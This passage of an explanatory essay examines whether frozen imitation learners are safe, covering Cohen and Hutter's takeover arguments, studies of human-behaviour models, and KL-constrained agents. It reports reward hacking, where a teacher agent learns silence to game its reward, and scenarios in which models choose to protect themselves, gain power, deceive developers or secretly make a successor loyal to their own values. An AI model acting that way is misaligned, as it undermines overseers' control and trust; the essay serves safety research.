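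Cohen and Hutter first reply that a planner inside the network wouldn't automatically have the three beliefs. The planner exists only if it helps to predict people, and beliefs about what happens after the next parameter update don't help with that. It could predict people just as well while treating each prediction as its entire existence. It also doesn't need a belief about which part of the world it is, and existing planning programs seem to work without one.

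This is a good reply for a network that trains on a finished log, because its outputs never change the data it gets next. It is less clear that the reply works for a network that has learned a great deal about the world. To predict people who read about AI, a network has to represent how developers train AI, so it already contains much of the information the planner would need. The planner would still need a link between that information and the network's own outputs. Cohen and Hutter are probably right that this link adds complexity, but they don't show that it adds much, and experiments on trained language models can test this more directly than argument can.

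Their second reply is that training would gradually remove the planner. The second network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner only has to approve that part's output, which a fixed "yes" would do equally well. Training should therefore replace the planner with a fixed "yes" or repurpose its parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner can't prevent this. If it withholds approval, the prediction gets worse and its parameters change. If it approves, its parameters will almost certainly still change a little, and it can't control how because its only choice is whether to approve.

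The planner and the imitating part might also share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that names the subject of a picture or the artist of a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, it gradually loses the ability to name artists as its parameters specialise in pictures. They expect a planner's unused abilities to fade in the same way. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's architecture, and they put more trust in arguments that don't depend on architecture.

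The second reply also depends on when training stops. Training removes an idle planner only if the planner's parameters can be put to better use, or if enough small random changes accumulate in them. Both processes may be slow late in training, when the model has little left to learn, and freezing the model stops them. The reply is a reason to expect fewer such planners after longer training, but it doesn't show whether a particular frozen model contains one.

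### Goal-directed parts and stories

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a predictor must decide what to think about next in order to predict well. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and control over humanity and its resources would help achieve that goal, as it would most others.

Cohen and Hutter answer that whatever makes these decisions has only ever affected a single computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. The view that its decisions have no further effects fits everything it has experienced, and is simpler than the view that they affect the rest of the Earth. It could learn otherwise if a computation accidentally disturbed the hardware and so affected the outside world. But engineers take great care to prevent this, and the decision-maker has no reason to look for a way to affect the outside world before it knows that one exists. Prediction is also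 a very short-term goal, while taking over the world takes time.

Yudkowsky's second argument, from 2023, is that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous by itself. A planning routine takes a goal and a list of available actions and returns a plan. If the plan is to manufacture computers by sending certain emails and drawing on a bank account, nothing happens until somebody sends the emails. Inside an imitator, the routine runs only to predict what a person would do. Developers do connect deployed imitators to email and perhaps to a bank account, but the plans that then take effect are the ones the person would have carried out, at the person's level of skill. The developers accepted that risk when they chose to copy that person.

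The sixth argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, who considered the scenario plausible enough to discuss but did not claim it was likely. In the story, a model that imitates human writing starts to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues that story as expected by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think a model would rarely make this mistake unless someone arranged it, because human authorship better explains the model's data. Even if it did, it would be imitating a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world, so the words that let a character succeed in a story would not work in reality.

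This argument is convincing about extinction, the only risk Cohen and Hutter set out to discuss, but less reassuring about smaller harms. Fiction writers can't write a working plan for world domination, but many could write a phishing email, and an imitator with an email account could send it while playing a villain.

### Faithful copies of people with too much power

In April 2024, Matthew Barnett responded on the Effective Altruism Forum to Cohen and Hutter's paper, which was still a manuscript. He agreed with its title but found its reasoning weak. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has ever been able to, so the historical record contains no evidence about what people would do if they suddenly could.

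Another commenter defended the paper, arguing that people usually gain power gradually and that most lose interest in more of it at some point. Somebody who received $10 million would probably invest it safely instead of taking risks to turn it into $10 trillion. A good imitator would behave the same way, so it would never come close to total control. The commenter added that hardly anyone would want extinction, because people seek power partly to win praise, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them.

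Barnett accepted that few people would wish for extinction, but he did not think it would be unusual to wish for enormous power. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted to acquire $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could get it and spend it freely. He still expected imitators to be safe, because he doubted they would become powerful enough to do such things. But he thought that relying only on an AI system's weakness was unsound in the long run.

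His estimate is only a guess, but if each of the five residents in Cohen's household has a 10% chance of being such a person, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them is. Running many copies of the household would not average out this risk, because every copy would include the same resident. The copies would also have a kind of power that no demonstrator has ever had, because Cohen planned for there to be many of them and for them to run fast.

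Wei Dai and other commenters warned Cohen in 2019 that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so accurate imitations of them may not be either. Dai asked whether imitators that managed other imitators would know what they were managing. If they did, they would probably work out that they were imitations too, a discovery the recorded people would never have made. The imitators might then panic, or develop ambitions to reshape the world according to their own ideals. Dai also asked what would happen if an imitator invented a childhood memory in conversation and later realised it had done so.

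Cohen agreed that a good enough imitation would start to suspect that it was running on a computer whenever a person would suspect the same. He considered such problems worth thinking about but minor next to the usual dangers of AI, and didn't expect copies of well-adjusted people to kill everyone, however strange their circumstances became. He gave several reasons why moderate errors about human values would not be catastrophic either:

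- Complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error about a person, not a small one.
- An imitator that understood how its values differed from people's would need an accurate model of people as well as its own values, so a simpler and more accurate model would exist.
- Operators could keep the work doable and the copies content, and an imitator would have to be very unlike a person to lead a revolt against everyone's interests.
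- Even in charge, people pursue their goals lazily and with common sense.

These reasons make extinction seem less likely, but most of them depend on how people behave in ordinary life. People may not stay lazy or sensible when they have thousands of tireless subordinates, and many rulers have done great harm despite their common sense. Better learning would not help, because if the household would behave badly in some situation, a more accurate model of it would do the same more reliably.

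When such worries came up, Cohen suggested asking whether the real people do the same thing when the system calls them in to choose an action. This works for an imitator that can still query its demonstrators, because it would query them in strange circumstances and learn from whatever they did. A frozen imitator can't query anyone, so its developers would have to put the household in those circumstances while they were still recording. They could stage some of them, such as an emergency or a tempting bribe. They could also ask the residents to pretend to be copies in charge of millions of other copies, but the log would then show how people act when they know they are pretending.

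## Experiments with frozen models of human behaviour

Experiments can measure how closely a frozen model copies people, at least in narrow tasks. Researchers have fitted models to records of chess games, psychology experiments, surveys and driving, then tested the frozen models on new behaviour. Most of these tests are open-loop, meaning that they compare the model's predictions with recorded actions, and the predictions don't affect which situation comes next. In a closed-loop test, the model acts, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

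### Predicting chess moves

Chess suits this research because websites store enormous numbers of games and rate every player's skill. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, which predicts the move a person would make, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. Maia's developers used games from the website Lichess to train a separate neural network for each band of player ratings. Unlike strong chess programs, Maia doesn't search through many possible continuations before it moves, and adding a search tended to make its predictions worse.

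*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that uses both players' ratings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which treats a game as a text whose words are moves. According to *Matilda* (2026), Maia-3 is the most accurate predictor so far.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 on fast chess games played between January 2023 and July 2025. The model receives the board, the seven previous positions and both players' ratings, and gives each possible move a probability. They tested it on 884,049 positions from 2022 games and measured how often its most probable move was the one the person played.

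| Model | Parameters | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network for the nearest rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

A score of 57.1% is better than it sounds. If 60% of players at some rating choose the same move in a position, a program that has to name one move can't be right more than 60% of the time. But the score doesn't measure most of what an imitator needs to get right. If players make a certain blunder 2% of the time, it is never the most probable move, so a model could give it zero probability without losing any accuracy.

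Maia-3's accuracy rose substantially when it received the seven previous positions, but adding more positions hardly improved it further. The best move almost never depends on how the players reached the position, but people follow plans, and their earlier moves reveal those plans. The result supports Cohen's choice to let a policy depend on everything seen and done so far. It doesn't show that a model can safely rely on that history when it acts alone, because humans made every earlier move in the test.

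The test also leaves out each game's first ten moves, which are easy to memorise, and everything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds, when play becomes more erratic. Monroe and colleagues removed the hurried moves from the training data as well. The score therefore doesn't cover people under the most time pressure, and Maia-3 was trained without examples of their play.

### Centaur and altered psychology experiments

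The household in Cohen's proposal would do many kinds of work, so a model of one game is a limited test. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. They built their model, Centaur, by taking Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and training it further on written records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The training left Llama's parameters fixed and adjusted a small added set, equal in number to 0.15% of them. Only the people's responses counted towards the log loss.

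They tested on a held-out tenth of the participants and on experiments missing from the training data. The table gives the average log loss per response, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
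| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur's log loss of 0.44 means that it assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to people's actual responses, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur outperformed them in all but one of the familiar experiments.

The new cover story had people choosing between magic carpets instead of spaceships. The third option was somewhat familiar, since the training data included other tasks with more than three options. The logic questions were the hardest test, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data. The questions came from material based on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. If every response was a choice among five answers, as on the LSAT, random guessing would score about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Further training improved Llama's predictions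 here, but perhaps not enough to make them useful.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur in closed loop in three experiments, feeding its own responses back to it. (They call this "open-loop", the reverse of the usage here.) In a gambling task with two options, it scored 54.12 on average and people scored 52.78. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 3 points. This is a loose standard, because 3 points is slightly more than one standard deviation of the human scores. The results of a second task are more impressive. In that task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever was just rewarded, and others mix the two. Separate runs of Centaur showed the same variety, so it had not simply learned to act like an average participant.

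Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and altered the text it received:

- With the instructions removed, it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order to choose the letter J every time, it still beat them on all four.
- With everything removed except the person's sequence of choices, it beat them on two.

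Every alteration made Centaur's predictions worse than with the original text, so it did use the instructions. But Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices, and doesn't truly understand the task.

The instruction to choose J is a poor test of an imitator, because the rest of the record still showed a person choosing other letters, and someone who has ignored an instruction for twenty rounds will probably ignore it in the next. The third result is more worrying. Given only the keys a person had pressed, Centaur sometimes predicted the next one better than models designed for the task, so a good score can come partly from continuing a pattern, as in the copycat problem.

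Other critics argue that a good fit does not show that Centaur works as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's proponents infer human-like workings from human-like output without defending that inference.

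Binz and colleagues also have evidence beyond people's choices. People respond more slowly when a choice is uncertain, and a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in their response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models and 75% for Llama. Centaur's internal activity also predicted human brain activity better after the extra training. However, these are correlations, and a system that works quite differently from a brain could produce them.

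An imitator doesn't have to think like a person if it acts like one, but its mechanism still matters because two systems can agree on every recorded task and differ on a new one. Centaur did well on six experiments outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games, which is some evidence that it can transfer to new tasks. But all six were psychology experiments with a short list of permitted responses.

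### Copies of particular people

Centaur imitates experimental participants in general, but the household proposal requires imitating particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate 1,052 American adults individually. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated the surveys and games two weeks later.

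The researchers gave a language model one person's interview, survey answers or both, and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. The person's record was an input rather than training data, so the model's parameters were the same for everybody. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

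| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of this study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, not the share of answers that matched. By the same measure, the best simulation built without training on other participants now scores about 92%, but always giving the most common answer scores 75%. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency a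 simulation closes. The interview and surveys together closed two-thirds of that gap.

The simulations were worse at predicting choices that cost people money. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error in the economic games was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to whatever earned the most money, and the personal information didn't correct this. This is a bad sign for imitators that will handle a client's money, because what people say about themselves may be a poor guide to what they do.

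In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from personal data, even on questions about attitudes. They used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, and invited the same people to 19 new studies. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the answer scale.

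| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| All of a person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation measures how well the model distinguishes one person from another on the same question. It improved with personal data but remained weak. Accuracy was 0.748 with personal data and nearly as high without it, so the 0.748 alone could easily mislead a developer into believing that the model had learned about individuals.

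Newer models may explain part of the disagreement. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks and found that simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the person they simulated 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. But the tests also differed in difficulty. Park and colleagues removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, yet the answer still appeared in the interview for about one scored question in ten, and there were grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues used new studies on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and storytelling, which is closer to giving an imitator new work.

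### Whether good predictions lead to good driving

Every action in driving changes what happens next, unlike a simulated survey answer, which has no effect on the next question. Researchers have scored many planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in both open and closed loop.

The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the planner's path and the recorded one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with published closed-loop results for seven planners in CARLA, a driving simulator. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

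| Planner | Open-loop error | Closed-loop driving score | Routes driven without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 9.54% |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 | 30.73% |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | 10.00% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 | 48.20% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 | 28.14% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 | 30.71% |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 | 7.72% |

UniAD has the smallest open-loop error but the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt drives much better than VAD, although their errors are almost identical. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving. With only seven planners, that is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.43). The figures in their table give a weaker correlation, about −0.14.

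Zhiqi Li and others showed in 2024 how easy the open-loop test can be. A simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, and nothing about the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset. This resembles the copycat problem, since cars mostly continue as they were going.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for the mismatch, including covariate shift. Open-loop tests also often penalise reasonable alternatives to what the driver did, and the other road users in these tests don't react to the planner.

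A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, predicts closed-loop performance much better. It scores a four-second path by whether the car would hit anything, stay on the road and make progress. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop performance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But NAVSIM achieves this by measuring competent driving, which someone must first define, instead of how closely the planner copies the recorded driver. It therefore gives up the advantage of using human conduct as the standard.

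Even this score can mislead. Of the eight planners, SafeDrive was the best at avoiding collisions in NAVSIM and third overall there, but it came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because they also say that the closed-loop protocol in this comparison scores slow driving separately. Eight planners are also a small sample, a planner's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and some planners may have had different training data for the two tests.

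Open-loop results are more useful to a developer improving one design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report that found a regular relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures within one family of networks as data and computing power grew. The relationship did not hold between families.

Closed-loop scores also need careful reading. In the protocol used for the seven planners, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.50 and each slow-driving infraction multiplies it by 0.70, so two slow-driving infractions lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners in simulated roadworks and found that their overall scores differed by only 0.02, although one made more progress by driving aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions.

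These scores don't show whether a planner is as safe as the driver it copies, because the comparisons include no human driver on the same routes. A smaller experiment in *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance* (Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) does compare frozen models with their demonstrators. The researchers recorded five people collecting coins in a virtual field. Over 50 eight-minute runs, the participants found about 244 of the 325 coins on average. The researchers fitted a separate network to each run by maximum likelihood and let it act for as many steps as an average human run. None of the 50 networks matched the human results.

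After further training with the coins as a reward, 39 of the 50 networks did better than the human average, so the networks were capable of a better policy than the one they had learned by imitation. Compounding error may partly explain the weaker imitation policy, but the networks also lacked information that the people had. They received their current position and the direction of the nearest visible coin, and had no memory of where they had been.

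### Rare acts and long deployments

Experiments like these are good for measuring average accuracy and finding common failures, such as simulated people who are too rational about money, but rare failures barely affect the averages. The margin of error on Maia-3's score is 0.1 percentage points, or about 880 of the test positions, so if it had made absurd moves in that many positions, its score would have been practically the same.

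Researchers can look for rare failures by constructing dangerous situations. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary driving recordings into realistic scenes in which another vehicle is on a collision course, and uses them to retrain and test planners. It also describes an earlier test, NeuroNCAP, in which planners with strong open-loop scores didn't necessarily cope with such scenes. Constructed scenes can expose failures that ordinary recordings would almost never reveal, but somebody has to think of each situation first, and the results don't show how often it will arise in use.

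Even a perfect score in the tests of Maia-3, Centaur and the simulated individuals would be weak evidence that a model would avoid the harms that most worry safety researchers. The tests never gave the model an opportunity to do serious harm, so they include no examples of it declining to do so. The worst a chess program can do is lose the game, and a simulated survey respondent has no client files it could leak.

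The tests are also much shorter than a deployment would be. NAVSIM covers four seconds at a time, and the coin task lasts eight minutes. Wang and colleagues describe how a planner that drives slightly too slowly might lose only about 2% of its progress score over four seconds, but on a longer route could miss a green light, fall behind and eventually run out of time.

A frozen model would also keep imitating people as they were when the recording stopped, even after they had changed. Park's participants answered about one question in five differently after only two weeks. Some of these differences are probably carelessness or indecision, but over several years many would be real changes of mind. Testing the effect of such changes directly would take years of new recordings. A simulation could replace those recordings only if it accurately modelled how the people, and everyone they deal with,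 would change.

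## Language models as frozen imitators

To build a large language model, developers first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text by minimising the log loss. This is behaviour cloning, with millions of writers as the demonstrators the network imitates. The result is a base model, whose parameters stop changing when training ends. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a language model does not carry information from one conversation with a person into the next.

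Within a conversation, however, the model's predictions depend on its context, which is all the text it has received and produced so far. Suppose that of every 100 documents that open with a list of payments, 99 are real ledgers and one is a novel about fraud. If each of the next three entries is five times as likely in the novel as in a real ledger, the odds that the document is a novel rise from 1:99 to 125:99. A good predictor should now continue the text more as a novelist would, and it can do this without any change to its parameters.

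Freezing a language model is different from Cohen's 2019 proposal to keep one candidate policy and discard the rest. A Bayes mixture is a fixed rule for turning a history into a prediction, and following that rule means reweighting the candidates after every step. Cohen and colleagues define their imitator this way in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The weights depend on the whole history, including what happens after the trusted humans stop acting. Training a base model selects a single setting of the parameters, but the network may still behave roughly like a mixture over writers.

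A test of a frozen language model therefore covers only the kinds of context it includes. Park and colleagues, for instance, simulated over a thousand different people with one set of parameters. The model's own output also becomes part of the context, so a few uncharacteristic sentences can change which writer it imitates. The story about a model that starts to write as a villain relies on this effect.

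### Tying a reward-seeking agent to an imitator

Developers rarely stop at a base model. They usually train it further by reinforcement learning, and to keep the result from drifting into strange behaviour, they penalise it for departing from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two:

KL(agent, imitator) = average of log₂ [agent's probability of its actions ÷ imitator's probability of the same actions]

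where the average is over what the agent does. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, taking it with certainty costs about 10 bits. An action with zero probability has an infinite cost. If the imitator were a perfect copy of a household that never deletes its ledger, no finite budget would allow the agent to delete it.

Real imitators are imperfect, and training limits a different quantity, KL(household, imitator). Suppose the household never deletes the ledger, but the imitator deletes it with probability 0.001. The imitation is excellent, with a divergence of about 0.0014 bits. An agent that deletes the ledger with the same probability as the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the household.

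The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how much an agent can gain from such imperfections. It assumes an imitator that uses the length prior and includes every program as a candidate. Take any goal and any kind of event that has never happened before. Once such an event occurs, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest expected value for that goal and satisfies

KL(policy, imitator) < K(goal) + K(event) + K(target) + *d*

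Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The target is a number that a search program needs in order to recognise a good enough policy. The constant *d* covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. Δ denotes the whole right-hand side. A small Δ is bad because even a tight budget then allows the policy.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take any candidate that predicts the household, and write a twin that copies it until the event happens and then pursues the goal almost as well as possible.
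2. The twin is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. The event has never happened, so the twin has fitted the log exactly as well as the original, and the ratio of their weights has not changed.
4. Every candidate has such a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. An agent that does what they predict pays at most Δ bits.

A Bayesian imitator has to remain this uncertain because it has no evidence about what the household would do after the event. The twins resemble the candidate policy that deletes files once it reads that it is one of seven billion copies. A candidate with a weight of one in a million hardly matters while the imitator acts alone, but an agent that searches for reward has an incentive to find it.

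Updating within the context keeps the total surprisal of the agent's actions under the imitator low. Suppose Δ is 20, and the ordinary candidates give each reward-seeking action a probability of one in a thousand. The agent's first such action has a surprisal of about 10 bits, the second 9, the third 1, and later ones almost none. After two actions the twins have about half the weight, so the imitator starts to predict more reward-seeking actions. If the weights had stayed as they were before the agent took over, every such action would have had a surprisal of about 10 bits.

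The number of recorded human actions doesn't appear in the theorem. More recording helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

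Whether this leads to disaster depends on the goal. The paper considers an agent that can permanently secure nearly maximal reward only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward, and that is clever enough to work this out. Adding up rewards takes very little code, so K(goal) is small.

Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. With a limit of 0.01, the agent can move one percentage point of probability onto whatever earns the most reward, even if the imitation is perfect and the household would never do it. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent takes an action more often than the imitator does only if that action is optimal for the agent's goal.

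The theorem applies less strongly to imitators that people can run. Each twin searches through possible policies, which takes little code but a great deal of computation, so a speed prior would give the twin very little weight. The paper acknowledges that its imitator is unrealistic, but argues that a problem with ideally careful reasoning should make us wary of real systems as they become more careful.

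### The teacher who stopped talking

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available base model, wrote the student's lines. A second program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

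Mixtral also served as the imitator. The usual method applies a fixed penalty for divergence at each token, but the researchers couldn't get this to work. The agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. They instead built a network that keeps total divergence over the whole episode within a budget, which they consider more robust than industry practice. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to collect much less reward than the others.

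The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral, earns 0.5, and is so short that many fit into an episode. Agents with a limit of 20 nats used most of it on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence and continuing it used very little. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Agents with a limit of 10 nats did not have enough to change the spacing and only partly managed to keep the conversation silent.

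GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent named first.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

An agent limited to 10 nats of divergence from the imitator can always do something that the imitator does about once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations recorded for training would include a teacher who repeatedly gave no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but diverged by more than 10 nats from the people the imitator imitates. This is a guess about the data, but it seems reasonable.

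Lengthening the episodes without raising the budget did not weaken the effect. Silences were about as frequent as in the shorter episodes with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token had fallen. Developers who watch only this average could therefore miss a permanent change in behaviour if the divergence needed to produce it occurs at the start.

The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives simple, unhuman behaviour enough probability for an agent to exploit, but it does not test the whole theory. Silence is simple, but not because it is optimal, so the result doesn't confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. The experiment also involved only one base model and a few runs, and the outcome was rude rather than dangerous.

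It is a much weaker argument against running the imitator by itself, since Cohen and colleagues note that such behaviour is fairly unlikely to appear in direct samples. But even fairly unlikely behaviour may occur too often in a widely used model, since something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happens about 45 times in a million.

### Avoiding what the human might not do

The proposed remedy is to replace the Bayes mixture with the cautious imitator that uses the lowest probability among the kept candidates. As long as the true policy is among them, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the household does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

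KL(agent, cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent, household)

An agent that stays within a budget measured against the cautious imitator therefore stays within the same budget measured against the household. If even one kept candidate rules out deleting the ledger, the lowest probability of that action is zero, so no finite budget permits it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out only actions that every candidate rules out, and in a new situation there are very few of these.

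However, the kept candidates may disagree so much that no action is acceptable, and the agent then has to stop or ask a person. According to the paper, the constraint will probably also limit how far the agent can surpass people, allowing "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe but not the best performance possible.

Cohen and colleagues' positive result is still only a theorem, because nobody has built a practical version for language models. Developers could train an ensemble of models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

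### How training text affects a base model

The argument so far concerns what an agent can extract from an imitator. A separate question is whether a model that has only ever predicted text behaves badly by itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only what their training text contained about AI.

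After this training, the researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action was acceptable, while the other would help an AI protect itself, gain power or deceive its developers. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

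| Training text | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% on AIs that misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% on AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

Other language models wrote the added text, which consisted of invented news reports, research papers, stories and other documents. It included about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario in the first column and none for those in the second. The first column may therefore partly show how well a model remembers very similar cases, so the second is better evidence of a general effect. In the second column, descriptions of well-behaved AIs still had a large effect, but descriptions of badly behaved ones had none.

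Choosing at random between the two options would produce the harmful one 50% of the time, and models of this size are weak by current standards, so the 45% is not good evidence of a base model's natural rate of treachery. The comparisons between models are more informative. Removing text about AI roughly halved the harmful choices in the textbook scenarios, so the ordinary model had apparently learned from that text how an AI is supposed to behave.

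These results measure what a model predicts a character called an AI assistant would choose. The model took no action based on its answers, and the results don't show that a base model has its own goals or would deceive anyone to reach them. They do suggest that collecting human writing isn't enough to determine whom a model imitates. A model trained on web text and then on a household's log may act like the household until something in the context identifies it as an AI, and then act like the AIs in the stories it was trained on.

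### Why incidents with deployed models are weak evidence

Most deployed language models have also had reinforcement learning, as Cohen and colleagues noted, so they are not pure imitators. When a deployed model lies to a user or breaks into a computer, the cause may be the reinforcement learning, the text it learned from, or both. The incident is therefore weak evidence about a model that only imitates. Good conduct is equally weak evidence, because developers also use reinforcement learning to make models behave well.

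Tice and colleagues found that later training can reverse which models choose harmful actions more often. They gave all four models the same further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs then chose the harmful action 9% of the time in the article scenarios, and the ordinary model 34%. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Somebody who saw only the finished models would wrongly conclude that the ordinary model had been the more harmful of those two before the further training.

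### Whether a frozen imitator can do new work

Even a safe imitator may be of little use if it can't work out anything new. AI safety researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes debated this in the comments on a plan Wyeth proposed. A person takes carefully vetted advice from a slightly smarter AI, a model learns to imitate the pair, and the model takes the person's place in the next round. Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe.

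Byrnes agreed that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person. He doubted that it can capture how a person figures things out over weeks and months, so he thought each round of copying would permanently lose some ability. Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too.

Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A network would train on records of AlphaZero improving from a beginner's rating to 2500, about grandmaster level. Its parameters would then be frozen, and the test is whether it could continue improving to 3500, far beyond any human. Wyeth said today's methods certainly could not do this. He thought a future imitation learner could, given a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

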